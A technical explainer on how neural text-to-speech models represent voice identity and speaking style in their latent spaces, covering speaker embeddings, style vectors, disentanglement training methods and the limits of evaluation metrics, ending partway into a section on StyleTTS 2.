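# Controlling voice identity and style through the latent space of neural text-to-speech models

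## How a text-to-speech model represents a voice

Text-to-speech (TTS) is the automatic conversion of text into speech. Older systems joined recordings of separate words end to end, as in the French railway announcements that Humeau (2026) recalls in *Why TTS Models Now Look Like LLMs*. Neural TTS models have since replaced them. These models learn from recordings and their transcripts how text corresponds to sound, so they can speak sentences that nobody has recorded. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that Alibaba's open model Qwen3-TTS learned from more than five million hours of speech in ten languages.

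A single text-to-speech model can speak in many voices because the voice is one of its inputs. The voice is given as a list of numbers, or as a short recording that the model converts into numbers. Changing these numbers makes the model speak the same text in a different voice, or in the same voice with a different mood. The set of all values the numbers can take is the model's latent space, and each point in it corresponds to a way of sounding. The space is called "latent" because the model learns its coordinates during training instead of using ones chosen by phoneticians, so people who want to control a voice have to discover which points produce which voices and moods.

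### From text to waveform

A speaker can say "The train leaves at nine" slowly or fast, flatly or indignantly, and each reading is correct. A model that receives only text cannot predict which reading a training recording contains, and it tends to overfit to incidental details of those recordings. *FastSpeech 2* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2020) is designed around this one-to-many relation and predicts the missing information in explicit steps. Those steps make it a good example to follow, even though newer designs have overtaken it.

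A conversion tool first turns the spelling into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. "Nine" becomes the three phonemes N, AY and N. A network turns each phoneme into a vector, and a duration predictor then assigns each phoneme a number of frames, each about 12 milliseconds long. If AY gets twenty frames, the vowel lasts a little under a quarter of a second. Two more predictors set the pitch and energy (roughly, loudness) of every frame. A decoder uses the vectors, durations, pitch and energy to produce a mel-spectrogram, which records how much energy each of 80 frequency bands holds in each frame. Two seconds of speech take about 172 frames, or nearly 14,000 numbers. Finally, a network called the vocoder converts the spectrogram into an audio waveform.

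That chain has no voice input because the original FastSpeech 2 learned from a single reader. *Phone-Level Prosody Modelling with GMM-Based MDN for Diverse and Controllable Speech Synthesis* (2021) shows the usual way to add one. Its multi-speaker version of FastSpeech 2 adds a list of 128 numbers, different for each speaker, to the text network's output vectors, so everything downstream depends on the speaker as well as the text.

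Many newer models work with speech tokens, which are codes from a finite set that each stand for a short slice of audio. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), the report on a model from the French company Mistral, describes one such model. A separate network, the codec, compresses each 80-millisecond frame of audio into 37 tokens. One is a "semantic" token, which carries mostly linguistic content, and the other 36 are "acoustic" tokens for the remaining detail. The model receives the tokens of a reference recording 3 to 30 seconds long, followed by the text. A transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, predicts the semantic tokens one after another. A smaller flow-matching network fills in the acoustic tokens by starting from random noise and moving it towards plausible values in eight steps. The codec then turns the tokens back into a waveform. The train sentence takes about 25 frames, or 925 tokens.

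The change of design affects how users can control speech. FastSpeech 2 has a pitch value for every frame, which a user can overwrite directly. Voxtral TTS has no pitch or duration stage. Timing and melody are spread through its tokens, so a user has to alter them through the reference recording or the model's internal values.

### Four recordings of one sentence

Suppose two people, Ruth and Daniel, each read the train sentence twice, first calmly and then angrily. The words are the same in all four recordings.

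Timbre is the quality of a voice that remains when pitch, loudness and timing are held equal. If Daniel matched Ruth's pitch and pacing exactly, listeners would still be able to tell them apart. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) trace timbre mainly to the shape and size of the vocal tract. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses of speech, and it accounts for most of the difference between calm Ruth and angry Ruth. Timbre and prosody each convey both identity and mood. Anger tightens the throat and so alters timbre, and Ruth's habitual rhythm helps listeners recognise her.

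A speaker embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents whose voice it is. Ideally, Ruth's two recordings would yield the same embedding, and Daniel's two would yield a different one. A style vector, also of fixed length, sets everything about the speech except its words, so the four recordings should yield four different style vectors. In some models the style vector includes the speaker's identity, and in others a separate embedding represents it. Styler's university lecture *TTS Voice Adaptation* uses "style" in the broad sense, which includes speaker, emotion and social background. The encoder is the part of a model that turns a recording into an embedding or style vector. Reference audio is any recording that a user supplies as an example of the wanted voice or manner.

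In a perfectly tidy latent space, the step from calm to angry would be the same for everyone:

v(Ruth, angry) − v(Ruth, calm) = v(Daniel, angry) − v(Daniel, calm)

One could then add that difference to another speaker's vector to make that speaker sound angry but still recognisably like the same person. Disentanglement is the degree to which real models allow one property of a voice to change without changing another.

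### Where the voice sits inside a model

The simplest way to represent a voice is with one global vector for the whole utterance. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that can take a speaker embedding of 192 numbers, which occupies a single position in the model's input sequence. Such a vector is easy to store, average with another or adjust slightly, but it can't record how a speaker's delivery changes from moment to moment in a particular sentence.

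The same model can instead keep a reference recording in its context, the sequence of inputs it uses while generating. Ten seconds of Ruth's speech then take up 150 frames of ten codes each. Clark and colleagues note that these codes carry prosody and recording conditions along with identity. Voxtral TTS doesn't accept emotion instructions, so Mistral's testers used this property to get an angry speaker by supplying an angry clip of the same person. This method is effective but coarse, since the user needs to have the right recording.

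Some systems also need a transcript of the reference, and continue from it as if the new text were the next sentence. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in this method by replacing one word of the transcript that accompanied the audio for Qwen3-TTS. With three-word transcripts, 65% of outputs were suspiciously long, which suggests repeated or invented words, although the test measures only duration and overcounts these errors. The false word also sometimes appeared in the speech. Other systems compromise between a single vector and a whole recording. *GEPARD* (2026), for example, compresses the reference into eight vectors, few enough to make the model less likely to copy the clip wholesale.

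The third place a model represents a voice is in its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to its output. There are far more of them than there are numbers in any embedding. ZONOS3-Mini has 11 layers, each 1,024 numbers wide, so two seconds of speech produce about 338,000 activations at the layer outputs, compared with 192 numbers in the embedding. No release provides controls for activations, and reaching them requires access to the weights. But they do contain information about the voice. In Confucius4-TTS, a model from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao, the network that predicts speech tokens also passes its activations to the network that produces the sound. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Confucius4-TTS* that they did this because activations preserve context useful for prosody and timbre, some of which discrete tokens lose.

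One system can represent a voice in several of these places, and designers can change which ones it uses. Alibaba's CosyVoice series uses a language model to plan speech tokens and a flow-matching model to render them. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the original version fed a speaker embedding to both parts, and that CosyVoice 2 removed it from the planner. In the resulting design, according to *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025), the planner mostly handles content, emotion and duration, and the renderer mostly handles identity. One would therefore work on the planner to make calm Ruth sound angry, and on the renderer to make her sound like Daniel. The separation is incomplete, because the planner still receives tokens from the reference recording. Code in *WhispSynth* (2026) shows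 that CosyVoice 3's renderer rescales the speaker embedding to length one before using it, so doubling every number in it has no effect.

The table shows where a user can supply a voice in the main openly released model families as of 2026. It uses Wang and colleagues' classification for the families they classified.

| Model family | How the voice enters |
|---|---|
| StyleTTS 2, Kokoro | Style vector |
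| XTTS, Chatterbox, IndexTTS | Speaker embedding |
| Qwen3-TTS | Speaker embedding, or recording with transcript |
| ZONOS3-Mini | Speaker embedding, or recording without transcript |
| Confucius4-TTS | Speaker embedding in the planner; embedding and recording in the renderer |
| CosyVoice 2 and 3 | Recording with transcript in the planner; embedding and recording in the renderer |
| F5-TTS | Recording with transcript |
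| MOSS-TTS, VoxCPM2 | Recording, transcript optional |
| Voxtral TTS | Recording without transcript |

All of them have activations. "Openly released" applies only partly to the last row, because Mistral published the weights of Voxtral TTS without the encoder that would let users add their own voices.

### Measuring a voice

Claims about voice control rest on a handful of scores, and each has a blind spot that matters for what follows.

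**Speaker similarity.** A speaker-verification network, built to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, turns each recording into an embedding. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Let calm Ruth be (2, 1, 2), angry Ruth (2, 3, 0) and calm Daniel (3, −1, −2). For the two Ruths, the products sum to 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 and the lengths are 3 and 3.61, so the similarity is 7 / (3 × 3.61) ≈ 0.65. For calm Ruth and Daniel, it is 1 / (3 × 3.74) ≈ 0.09. These values are close to the averages that *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) reports for a sample of read English, which are 0.66 for pairs of recordings by one speaker and 0.09 for pairs by different speakers. The scale depends on the network, so scores from different networks are not comparable.

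Carbonneau and colleagues tested what these embeddings contain by trying to predict measurable features of speech from them. They could predict pitch range and features related to timbre well, but not speaking rate or the lengths of sounds. So the score might hardly change if an edit gave Ruth a stranger's rhythm, yet it does change with noise or equalisation, which have nothing to do with Ruth. When the researchers sorted one person's recordings into short and long ones, the networks partly separated the two groups, as if they came from different people.

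A high similarity score can mislead. Clark and colleagues compared TTS systems across 55 test sets and found that genuine second recordings of a speaker averaged 73.8 (cosine similarity times 100), while clones by two systems reached 83.1. The clones probably scored higher because they imitate a particular clip, including the effect of the microphone, whereas a real person recorded on another occasion does not.

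Listeners also disagree with the similarity score. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (Zhong, Ross and colleagues, 2026), 47 Scottish and Australian listeners rated the speaker similarity of synthetic versions of voices from their own regions. Their ratings showed almost no correlation with the scores of two verification networks (−0.11 and 0.05), though the test used only four voices and cleaned-up recordings. Verification networks can also disagree with one another. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), one network scored a system significantly better on queer and transgender voices than on other voices, a second scored it significantly worse, and a third found no difference.

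ZONOS3-Mini scores higher with speaker embeddings (81.2) than with raw recordings (69.8). Baroudi and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen3-TTS on clean read speech, where the composite speaker score was 80.2 with the recording in context and 61.5 with the embedding alone, although the embedding gave more lifelike prosody on all four of their corpora. Both results may be right, because the models were trained differently. But ZONOS3-Mini's embedding comes from a network trained to tell speakers apart, and another network trained for the same purpose computes the score, which probably favors the embedding.

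**Word error rate** (WER) measures intelligibility. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and the score is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original text. One wrong word in a five-word sentence gives a WER of 20%. Two different speakers can both score zero, whether calm or angry, so WER can help detect when an edit has garbled the speech but doesn't measure voice identity or style. The score also depends on the recogniser. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, real recordings had a WER of 9.5%, which was worse than several of the synthetic systems.

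**Listener opinion scores** include the mean opinion score (MOS), for which listeners rate clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). *TTSDS2* (2025) describes two common variants, in which listeners compare two clips on a scale from −3 to +3 or rate how alike two speakers sound on a five-point scale. Scores from different studies are hard to compare. FastSpeech 2 scored 3.83 in 2020, against 4.30 for real recordings, but *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) points out that what listeners rate as "excellent" shifts as they get used to better systems. The wording of the question matters as much. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), people heard the same lines from actors and from six commercial systems. They picked the system in 19% of trials when asked which agent sounded more like a real person,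 and in 36% when asked which they would rather talk to.

**Automatic quality predictors** such as UTMOS are networks trained to predict the opinion score from the audio alone. They are easy to run, and nearly every paper reports one. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the clip with the higher score was the one people preferred. UTMOS agreed with listeners 89% of the time on older synthetic speech with audible flaws. On clean commercial speech it agreed 51% of the time, which is about chance, though listeners often disagreed with each other on those clips. Girard and colleagues found that UTMOS, its successor and a third predictor all scored the human actors below every synthetic system.

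The predictors do detect damaged audio. When Asonitis and colleagues added noise to clean clips, the predictors almost always scored the original higher. This makes them useful for detecting when someone has pushed a voice vector so far that the audio starts to break up. But they also scored the original higher 95% of the time when the copy's pitch was raised by three semitones, so a lower score after a deliberate change of voice may reflect only the change itself.

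## Training a model to separate voice from style

A text-to-speech model learns its latent space by adjusting its parameters until it can reproduce recordings. A vector ends up holding whatever information helped with that, which may include the effects of the speaker's microphone. As a result, the same step from calm to angry may not work for every speaker. Designers who want identity in one vector and mood in another have to set up the training to separate them.

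### One row per speaker

The simplest arrangement is a table with a row of numbers for each speaker. *Hierarchical Generative Modeling for Controllable Speech Synthesis* (Hsu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used one as a baseline, with 128 numbers for each of 1,172 audiobook readers. When such a model trains on a sentence, it looks up the speaker's row and produces a spectrogram. Training then adjusts both the model's weights and the numbers in that row to reduce the difference between this spectrogram and the real one.

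Ruth's row is the only input, apart from the text, that distinguishes her sentences from Daniel's, so it encodes everything that stays constant across her recordings. That can include the microphone and the room, since people who record at home tend to use the same ones each time. The baseline's speech had a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.3 decibels for eight readers with clean recordings and 9.7 decibels for nine readers with noisy recordings, so the model had learned the noise along with the voice.

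A table also has no row for a speaker who wasn't in the training data. One can add a row by freezing the rest of the model and training only that row on the new speaker's recordings, which is roughly how the company MiniMax offers higher-fidelity clones, according to *MiniMax-Speech* (2025). Zero-shot cloning needs a faster method, so it uses a network that computes the vector directly from a recording.

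### Reusing a network that recognises speakers

Speaker recognition already provides such a network. During training, the network condenses a recording into a vector, and a final layer converts the vector into a probability for each training speaker. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct speaker. After training, engineers discard the final layer and use the vector, which also works for new speakers. The review *Multimodal Intelligence* (2019) describes two common versions. The network behind d-vectors classifies short frames, while the one behind x-vectors pools information from the whole utterance before classifying it. ECAPA-TDNN, which is popular in speech synthesis, also pools over the utterance.

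This loss trains the vector to distinguish speakers, but it doesn't penalise other information in the vector. The vector can still encode Ruth's anger if that never causes the network to confuse her with somebody else. Engineers often add noise and simulated microphones to the training recordings so that each speaker label goes with many acoustic conditions, but this helps only with the conditions they vary.

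Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS2 Technical Report*, describe an open model, ZONOS2, that takes its speaker embedding from a pre-trained ECAPA-TDNN network, which converts a clip of speech into 2,048 numbers. The team found that, besides the speaker's voice, these numbers encoded the clip's length, background noise, exact words and pause positions. During training, the clip was the same recording that the model had to reproduce, so the model could get the words and pauses from the embedding instead of learning how text corresponds to speech, and it overfitted before it had learned to clone voices well.

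Their remedy was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for directions w in the embedding space with a high ratio

J(w) = (variance between speakers along w) / (variance within each speaker along w)

Suppose that Ruth's recordings average 2 along some direction and Daniel's average −2, and that each person's recordings scatter around their average with a variance of 1. The variance between the two averages is 4, so J = 4. Along another direction, the averages are 0.1 and −0.1, and each person's recordings scatter with a variance of 4 as the background noise changes, so J = 0.0025. LDA keeps the first direction and suppresses the second. ZONOS2 keeps 1,024 numbers this way, but Clark and colleagues still had to add a second phase of training to get good clones. LDA also depends on the recordings used. If Ruth recorded only calm sentences, her calmness would look like part of her identity.

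Another option is to train the speaker encoder together with the synthesiser. On Chinese speech, *MiniMax-Speech* reports a word error rate of 1.25% for an encoder trained this way and 1.40% for a fixed speaker-verification embedding. The paper concludes in favour of joint training, although the fixed embedding had higher speaker similarity (0.746 against 0.730), a measure that is probably biased towards such embeddings. Joint training has a problem similar to that of ZONOS2. When the reference was identical to the target recording, the words leaked through the encoder and the speech got worse.

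### Squeezing a recording through a bottleneck

Speaker recognition works because every recording has a known speaker, but few recordings have style labels, so researchers looked for ways to learn style vectors without them. In the usual method, a reference encoder takes as input the same recording that the model has to reproduce, and passes only a short vector to the synthesiser.

Keeping the vector short is supposed to separate voice from style. The synthesiser already gets the words from the text, so encoding them in the vector would waste its limited space. The error falls fastest if the vector encodes what the text leaves out, such as pitch, pace and mood. If the synthesiser also gets a speaker label, encoding identity in the vector would waste space too.

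Hsu and colleagues trained a model with a 16-number style vector on 84 professional speakers, without speaker labels. The style vector encoded the speaker's identity because the model had nowhere else to represent it. Simple classifiers could identify the speaker from those 16 numbers in 95.4% of 234 held-out recordings, compared with about 2% for guessing among the 44 test speakers.

The size of the latent vector is hard to choose. Chang, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022) point out in *Style Equalization* that the reference and the target are the same recording in training but different recordings in use. In use, a large vector can carry words from the reference into the new sentence, which is called content leakage, while a small vector loses style. When Hsu and colleagues doubled their vector from 16 to 32 numbers, the share of frames with the wrong pitch or voicing fell from 51% to 43%,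 but it became harder to work out what each number did.

Global style tokens, which Yuxuan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018, tighten the bottleneck by allowing only blends of a small set of learned vectors:

s = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w_K t_K

Here s is the style vector, the t's are the tokens (unrelated to speech tokens), and the weights w are positive and sum to one. The tokens start out random, and training adjusts them. Afterwards, a person can increase one token's weight and listen to what changes. Hsu and colleagues tried a version with 16 tokens and found it overly sensitive. Setting one weight to −0.1 produced a tremolo in one sample and an unnaturally long first syllable in another. They also noted that changing the speed through style tokens also changed the pitch.

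Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Representations for Style Control and Transfer in End-to-End Speech Synthesis*, instead put a price on information. They added a variational autoencoder to Tacotron 2, a model that predicts a spectrogram frame by frame. For each of 32 latent dimensions, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model draws z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. The loss is

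Loss = KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)] − E[log p(x|z,t)] + L_stop

where x is the recording, t the text, q(z|x) the distribution from the encoder and p(z) the standard bell curve. The middle term is the reconstruction error, and L_stop teaches the model where to end the sentence. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the price. For a single dimension it equals

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds no KL penalty, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the recording. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds a penalty of about 2.3, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that.

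Early in training, encoding information in the vector doesn't improve the speech, because the synthesiser hasn't yet learned to use the vector. In Zhang and colleagues' first attempts, the KL term fell to almost zero and stayed there, so the vector carried almost no information. They fixed this by giving the KL term a tiny weight at first, raising it gradually, and applying the term only once every 100 steps (later every 400).

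The model was then trained on 105 hours of speech from one audiobook narrator. Raising dimension 6 raised the pitch, and raising dimension 10 made it vary more. Listeners judged the model's speech closer in style to a reference than a style-token model's speech. The only evidence that the dimensions are independent is a few spectrograms, and a model trained on a single narrator can't show whether style separates from identity.

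Hsu and colleagues gave the latent space more structure. Their model first picks one of ten classes, y, and then draws a 16-number vector from that class's own bell curve. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z,t,s)] − E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|y))] − KL(q(y|x) ‖ p(y))

where s is the speaker label. The classes make the space easier to read. When the researchers added noise to half of the training recordings, four classes came to represent noisy speech and six clean speech. A single dimension controlled the noise level: its variance between classes was 21.5 times its variance within them, and the next-highest ratio was 0.6. With the vector set to the middle of a clean class, the model produced clean speech even for two speakers whose training recordings were all noisy. Listeners gave that speech 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for style tokens and 4.48 for real clean recordings.

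Pitch and speed separated less completely. In a model of a single narrator, changing the pitch dimension raised the average pitch from 178 to 204 hertz and left the duration at 3.5 seconds. Changing the speed dimension lengthened the duration from 3 to 4 seconds, but it also lowered the pitch from 197 to 183 hertz. People raise their pitch a little when they talk faster, so the model may have learned a real pattern in speech.

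For identity, the same team added a second latent space in which every training speaker has a narrow bell curve. The speaker encoder and the style encoder have the same architecture, but they learn different information because the speaker encoder must place both Ruth's calm and angry recordings near her mean. Their positions in the speaker space can therefore carry little information about her mood. If the curves shrink to zero width, each speaker has one fixed vector, as in a lookup table.

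### Why recordings alone are not enough

That last design works because of the speaker labels and the narrow curves, both of which people chose. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that some such choice is unavoidable.

Their theorem concerns a list z of two or more hidden factors that vary independently. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while (almost everywhere) every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z:

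∂f_i(u)/∂u_j ≠ 0 for all i and j

Take two factors, depth of voice a and anger b, each following a standard bell curve. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The numbers u and v also follow independent standard bell curves, and a and b can be recovered from them exactly. A model that uses u and v as its coordinates can therefore generate the same recordings as one that uses a and b, and equally often. Unlabelled recordings, however many, can't be used to tell which model is the "right" one. The difference matters a lot to a user, because raising a makes the voice deeper, while raising u makes it both deeper and angrier. To add one unit of anger alone, the user would have to know to raise u by 0.71 and lower v by 0.71.

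The Tacotron 2 model of Zhang and colleagues has this ambiguity. Rotating z leaves its prior unchanged, and the synthesiser first multiplies z by a learned matrix, so a different matrix could undo any rotation and produce identical speech. Some of the latent dimensions were still meaningful, presumably because of other details of the network.

This is compatible with the theorem, which covers arbitrary data. Real data may have structure that leads a particular model to the desired solution, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges. Relying on such structure is risky. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six disentanglement methods. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random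 seed accounted for the rest. These were small models of simple pictures, so the percentages may not hold for speech. But the researchers also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels, and that problem does apply to speech. Checking whether a speech model has separated anger from identity therefore requires at least a few recordings whose speaker and mood are known.

### What labels and paired recordings add

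Labels can tie the coordinates of a latent space to known meanings, even when only a small share of the recordings is labelled. In *Interactive Text-to-Speech System via Joint Style Analysis*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had style labels (happy, sad, neutral, angry, rushed or soft) for only 7% of their recordings. They trained a classifier on these and an outside collection of acted emotions, ran it on the unlabelled recordings, and gave its six probabilities to the synthesiser as a style vector. In 330 trials, listeners chose which of two clips had the same style as a third. They were right 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

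However, the labels limit what the model can learn. A vector of six probabilities cannot represent sarcasm. The labelled training set contained only 35 sad utterances, and the classifier missed both sad utterances in the test set.

Paired recordings also help a model separate voice from style. When a speaker reads the same sentence calmly and then angrily, the two recordings share a voice and words but differ in emotion. In the Emotional Speech Database, which is used in much of this research, each of 20 speakers reads 350 sentences in five emotional states. A model that is given the calm recording as its reference and trained to produce the angry one can't copy the emotion from the reference, so it has to take the anger from its other input.

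*MiniMax-Speech* reports that when the reference had the same emotion as the target, the output depended too heavily on the reference and the emotion setting had little influence. With neutral references, the setting worked and the speech was most expressive. MiniMax also collected readings of the same text in several emotions, so that the model couldn't predict the emotion from the words.

Chang and colleagues rely instead on the assumption that words change from moment to moment, while a person's voice and microphone mostly don't. Their method uses an unrelated recording as the reference, computes the difference between its average features and those of the target, and adds that difference to every frame. Averaging over time destroys the order of the sounds, so very little of the target's wording gets through. On a collection of audiobook speech, their model matched real recordings for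 style (listeners rated both 3.5), with a content error rate of 9.5%, compared with 6.6% for the real speech. But the assumption only separates words from everything else. It doesn't separate identity, mood and room noise from one another, because all three stay fairly constant.

### Training against a speaker classifier

With speaker labels, one can also attack identity in the style vector directly. The method is adversarial training. A classifier tries to name the speaker from the emotion vector e, and its loss is

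L_spk = −log q(speaker | e)

The classifier's weights change so as to reduce L_spk. The encoder that produces e changes so as to reduce

L_encoder = L_TTS − λL_spk

where L_TTS is the ordinary synthesis loss and λ sets how hard to push. The minus sign means that the encoder improves when the classifier does worse. With ten speakers, a classifier that gives the right one a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. If the encoder removes every clue, the best the classifier can do is 0.1 for each speaker, and its loss rises to 2.30.

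Gradient reversal is a convenient way to run both updates at once. It adds a layer between the encoder and the classifier that passes e forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The same method works in the other direction, to remove emotion from the identity vector. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) does this by training a speaker embedding on the speaker loss minus a weighted emotion loss.

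*Cross-speaker Emotion Transfer by Manipulating Speech Style Latents* (2023) explains why it is useful to separate voice from style. If style vectors contain speaker identity, the direction from neutral to angry contains some of it too, and moving along that direction can make the speech sound like a different person.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that the encoder removes the speaker's identity, because the encoder only has to defeat one particular classifier, and a stronger one might still identify the speaker. A subtler problem arises when speaker and emotion are correlated in the data. *SelfTTS* (Ueda, Lima and colleagues, 2026) considers a collection in which only one person ever sounds emotional. Any trace of emotion then also helps identify the speaker, and the classifier can't use the labels to separate the two. *SelfTTS* proposes a method that uses no labels at this step.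 One small network tries to predict the speaker vector from the emotion vector, another does the opposite, and gradient reversal penalises both encoders when these predictions succeed. In a test on two speakers for whom the model had only neutral recordings, thirty listeners gave it the best score for emotion among the compared systems, but the second-best for naturalness and speaker similarity.

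IndexTTS2, an open model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, uses gradient reversal on a larger scale. It accepts one recording for the voice and another for the emotion, so a user could supply calm Ruth and angry Daniel and ask for angry Ruth. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *IndexTTS2*, describe how they trained the part that plans the speech tokens:

1. The planner trains on 55,000 hours of speech with a speaker vector c and no emotion vector.
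2. The team freezes the speaker encoder and adds an emotion vector e, so that the planner now receives c + e. The emotion encoder trains with gradient reversal on 135 hours of emotional speech from 361 people.
3. The team freezes both encoders and trains the rest on the full data again.

The order matters. By the second stage, c already provides the voice and can no longer change, so e gains little by describing it. The loss in that stage is

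L = −(1/(T+1)) Σ log q(y_t) − α log q(e)

The first part measures how well the planner predicts the speech tokens y_t. In the second, q(e) is the probability that the classifier gives to the right speaker, and α is a weight. The reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient only for the encoder, so the formula doesn't show the reversal.

For the test, twelve people recorded three sentences in each of seven emotional states. Listeners scored IndexTTS2 at 4.22 out of 5 for emotion, and none of the five other systems scored above 3.37. Without the staged training, its score fell to 2.82 and speaker similarity fell from 0.836 to 0.773. The training recipe as a whole clearly matters, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it with only the gradient reversal removed, so the reversal's contribution is unknown. Another safeguard may also contribute to the results. The network that renders the sound takes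 its speaker embedding from the voice recording alone, so it can restore Ruth's timbre even if some of Daniel's gets into the tokens.

StyleTTS 2 also has two encoders, but divides their work between sound and prosody, so identity can pass through both.

### How much still leaks

Researchers mostly measure leakage with probes. They compute vectors for a set of recordings, train a simple classifier to predict a property that the vectors shouldn't contain, and test it on recordings it hasn't seen.

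Speaker embeddings do badly on such tests. *Emotional Styles Hide in Deep Speaker Embeddings* (2025) tested three standard networks, including ECAPA-TDNN, on two collections of emotional speech and found that the embeddings reflected emotion strongly enough to interfere with sorting the recordings by speaker. *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022) also found emotion in speaker embeddings, along with traces of the recording session and a surprising sensitivity to the words. *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (2019) found information about the recording channel in embeddings trained using only speaker labels. The ZONOS2 team's experience agrees with these results and goes beyond what a probe can show, which is only that the information is present, because ZONOS2 used that information and performed worse as a result.

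Identity can also leak into style, and how much depends on the design. *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) compared vectors designed to hold only prosody with averaged activations from WavLM, a general-purpose speech network. Linear classifiers using the WavLM vectors were 72% accurate at identifying the speaker and 100% accurate at identifying the sentence. With prosody vectors from TransfSeq-AE, one of the paper's own methods, accuracy was 40% for speakers and 41% for sentences. Some of the remaining speaker information may be impossible to remove, since a person's habitual rhythm is a clue to their identity.

 

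If only one speaker in the recordings has a given accent, a probe for that accent may just detect that speaker's voice. The accent probes in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, used recordings that included only one Welsh speaker and one New Zealander. Emotion probes have the same problem when only one actor performs an emotion.

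Researchers can also test whether leakage does any harm. *Speaker and Style Disentanglement of Speech Based on Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2024) compares speaker verification error rates on pairs of recordings in which a person expresses the same emotion and pairs in which the emotions differ. If emotion had leaked into the speaker embedding, the pairs with different emotions should cause more errors. The paper reports that its speaker embedding performed well on those pairs, even for Mandarin speakers absent from its training data.

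Listeners' ratings of speaker similarity also partly reflect the acoustic conditions of the recordings. When Hsu and colleagues removed the background noise from cloned voices, the ratings dropped to 3.11 out of 5, from 3.83 for the baseline's noisy clones. Genuine recordings of one person under different acoustic conditions scored only 3.30.

The most optimistic finding comes from *DUET* (2026), which trained probes to detect emotion and speaker from the activations of frozen speech models. At the layer where emotion was easiest to detect, the emotion directions were nearly perpendicular to the speaker directions. This suggests that the models separated the two properties without being trained to, but the evidence is fairly weak because directions in a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in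 magnitude. A better test is to push the activations along the emotion direction and check whether the speaker changes.

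## Style vectors in StyleTTS 2 and Kokoro

StyleTTS 2 and its small descendant Kokoro represent a voice as a list of 256 numbers that a user can edit. The first 128 set the timbre and the other 128 set the timing and intonation. StyleTTS 2 divides the numbers according to which part of the network uses them. Both parts need information about the speaker, so the division does not give designers the separation of identity from style that they want.

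### Why there are two encoders

*StyleTTS 2* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2023) builds on the team's earlier model, StyleTTS, which had one style encoder. The predictors used the encoder's style vector to predict the duration of each phoneme and the pitch and energy of each frame, and the decoder used the same vector to turn the text and those values into sound. In training, the encoder and decoder first learned to reconstruct recordings, using pitch and energy measured from those recordings. The team then froze both and trained the predictors, so the predictors had to use a style vector learned for reconstruction.

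StyleTTS 2 trains all its components together, so training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce errors in both sound and timing. A change that improves the timbre can make the durations worse, and the next adjustment may undo it. Li and colleagues found that training became unstable, and they attributed this to the encoder having to represent acoustic and prosodic information at once. They added a second encoder with the same architecture. Both encoders receive the same recording, but the acoustic one serves only the decoder and the prosodic one serves only the predictors. The predictors also have their own text encoder, a language model trained on Wikipedia articles converted into phonemes.

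To test the split, the team trained a version without the prosodic encoder. Listeners comparing it with the full model on a scale from −6 to +6 rated it 0.35 lower. Automatic measures also worsened slightly, with word error rate rising from 6.5% to 6.9% and pitch error from 0.651 to 0.663. Because the models in this test had learned from a single narrator, the result shows that the split makes speech more natural, but not whether it separates identity from mood. For speakers absent from the training data, listeners rated the similarity of StyleTTS 2's clones at 4.03 out of 5, against 4.01 for the original StyleTTS. That difference was not statistically significant, so the second encoder probably did little for identity.

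### How the style vector changes the sound

The style vector acts on the network through adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a method that researchers first used to repaint photographs in the style of a painting. Inside the decoder, speech takes the form of many channels, each of which is a sequence of values over time. AdaIN erases each channel's level and range, and then uses the style vector s to set new ones:

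AdaIN(x, s) = g(s) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + b(s)

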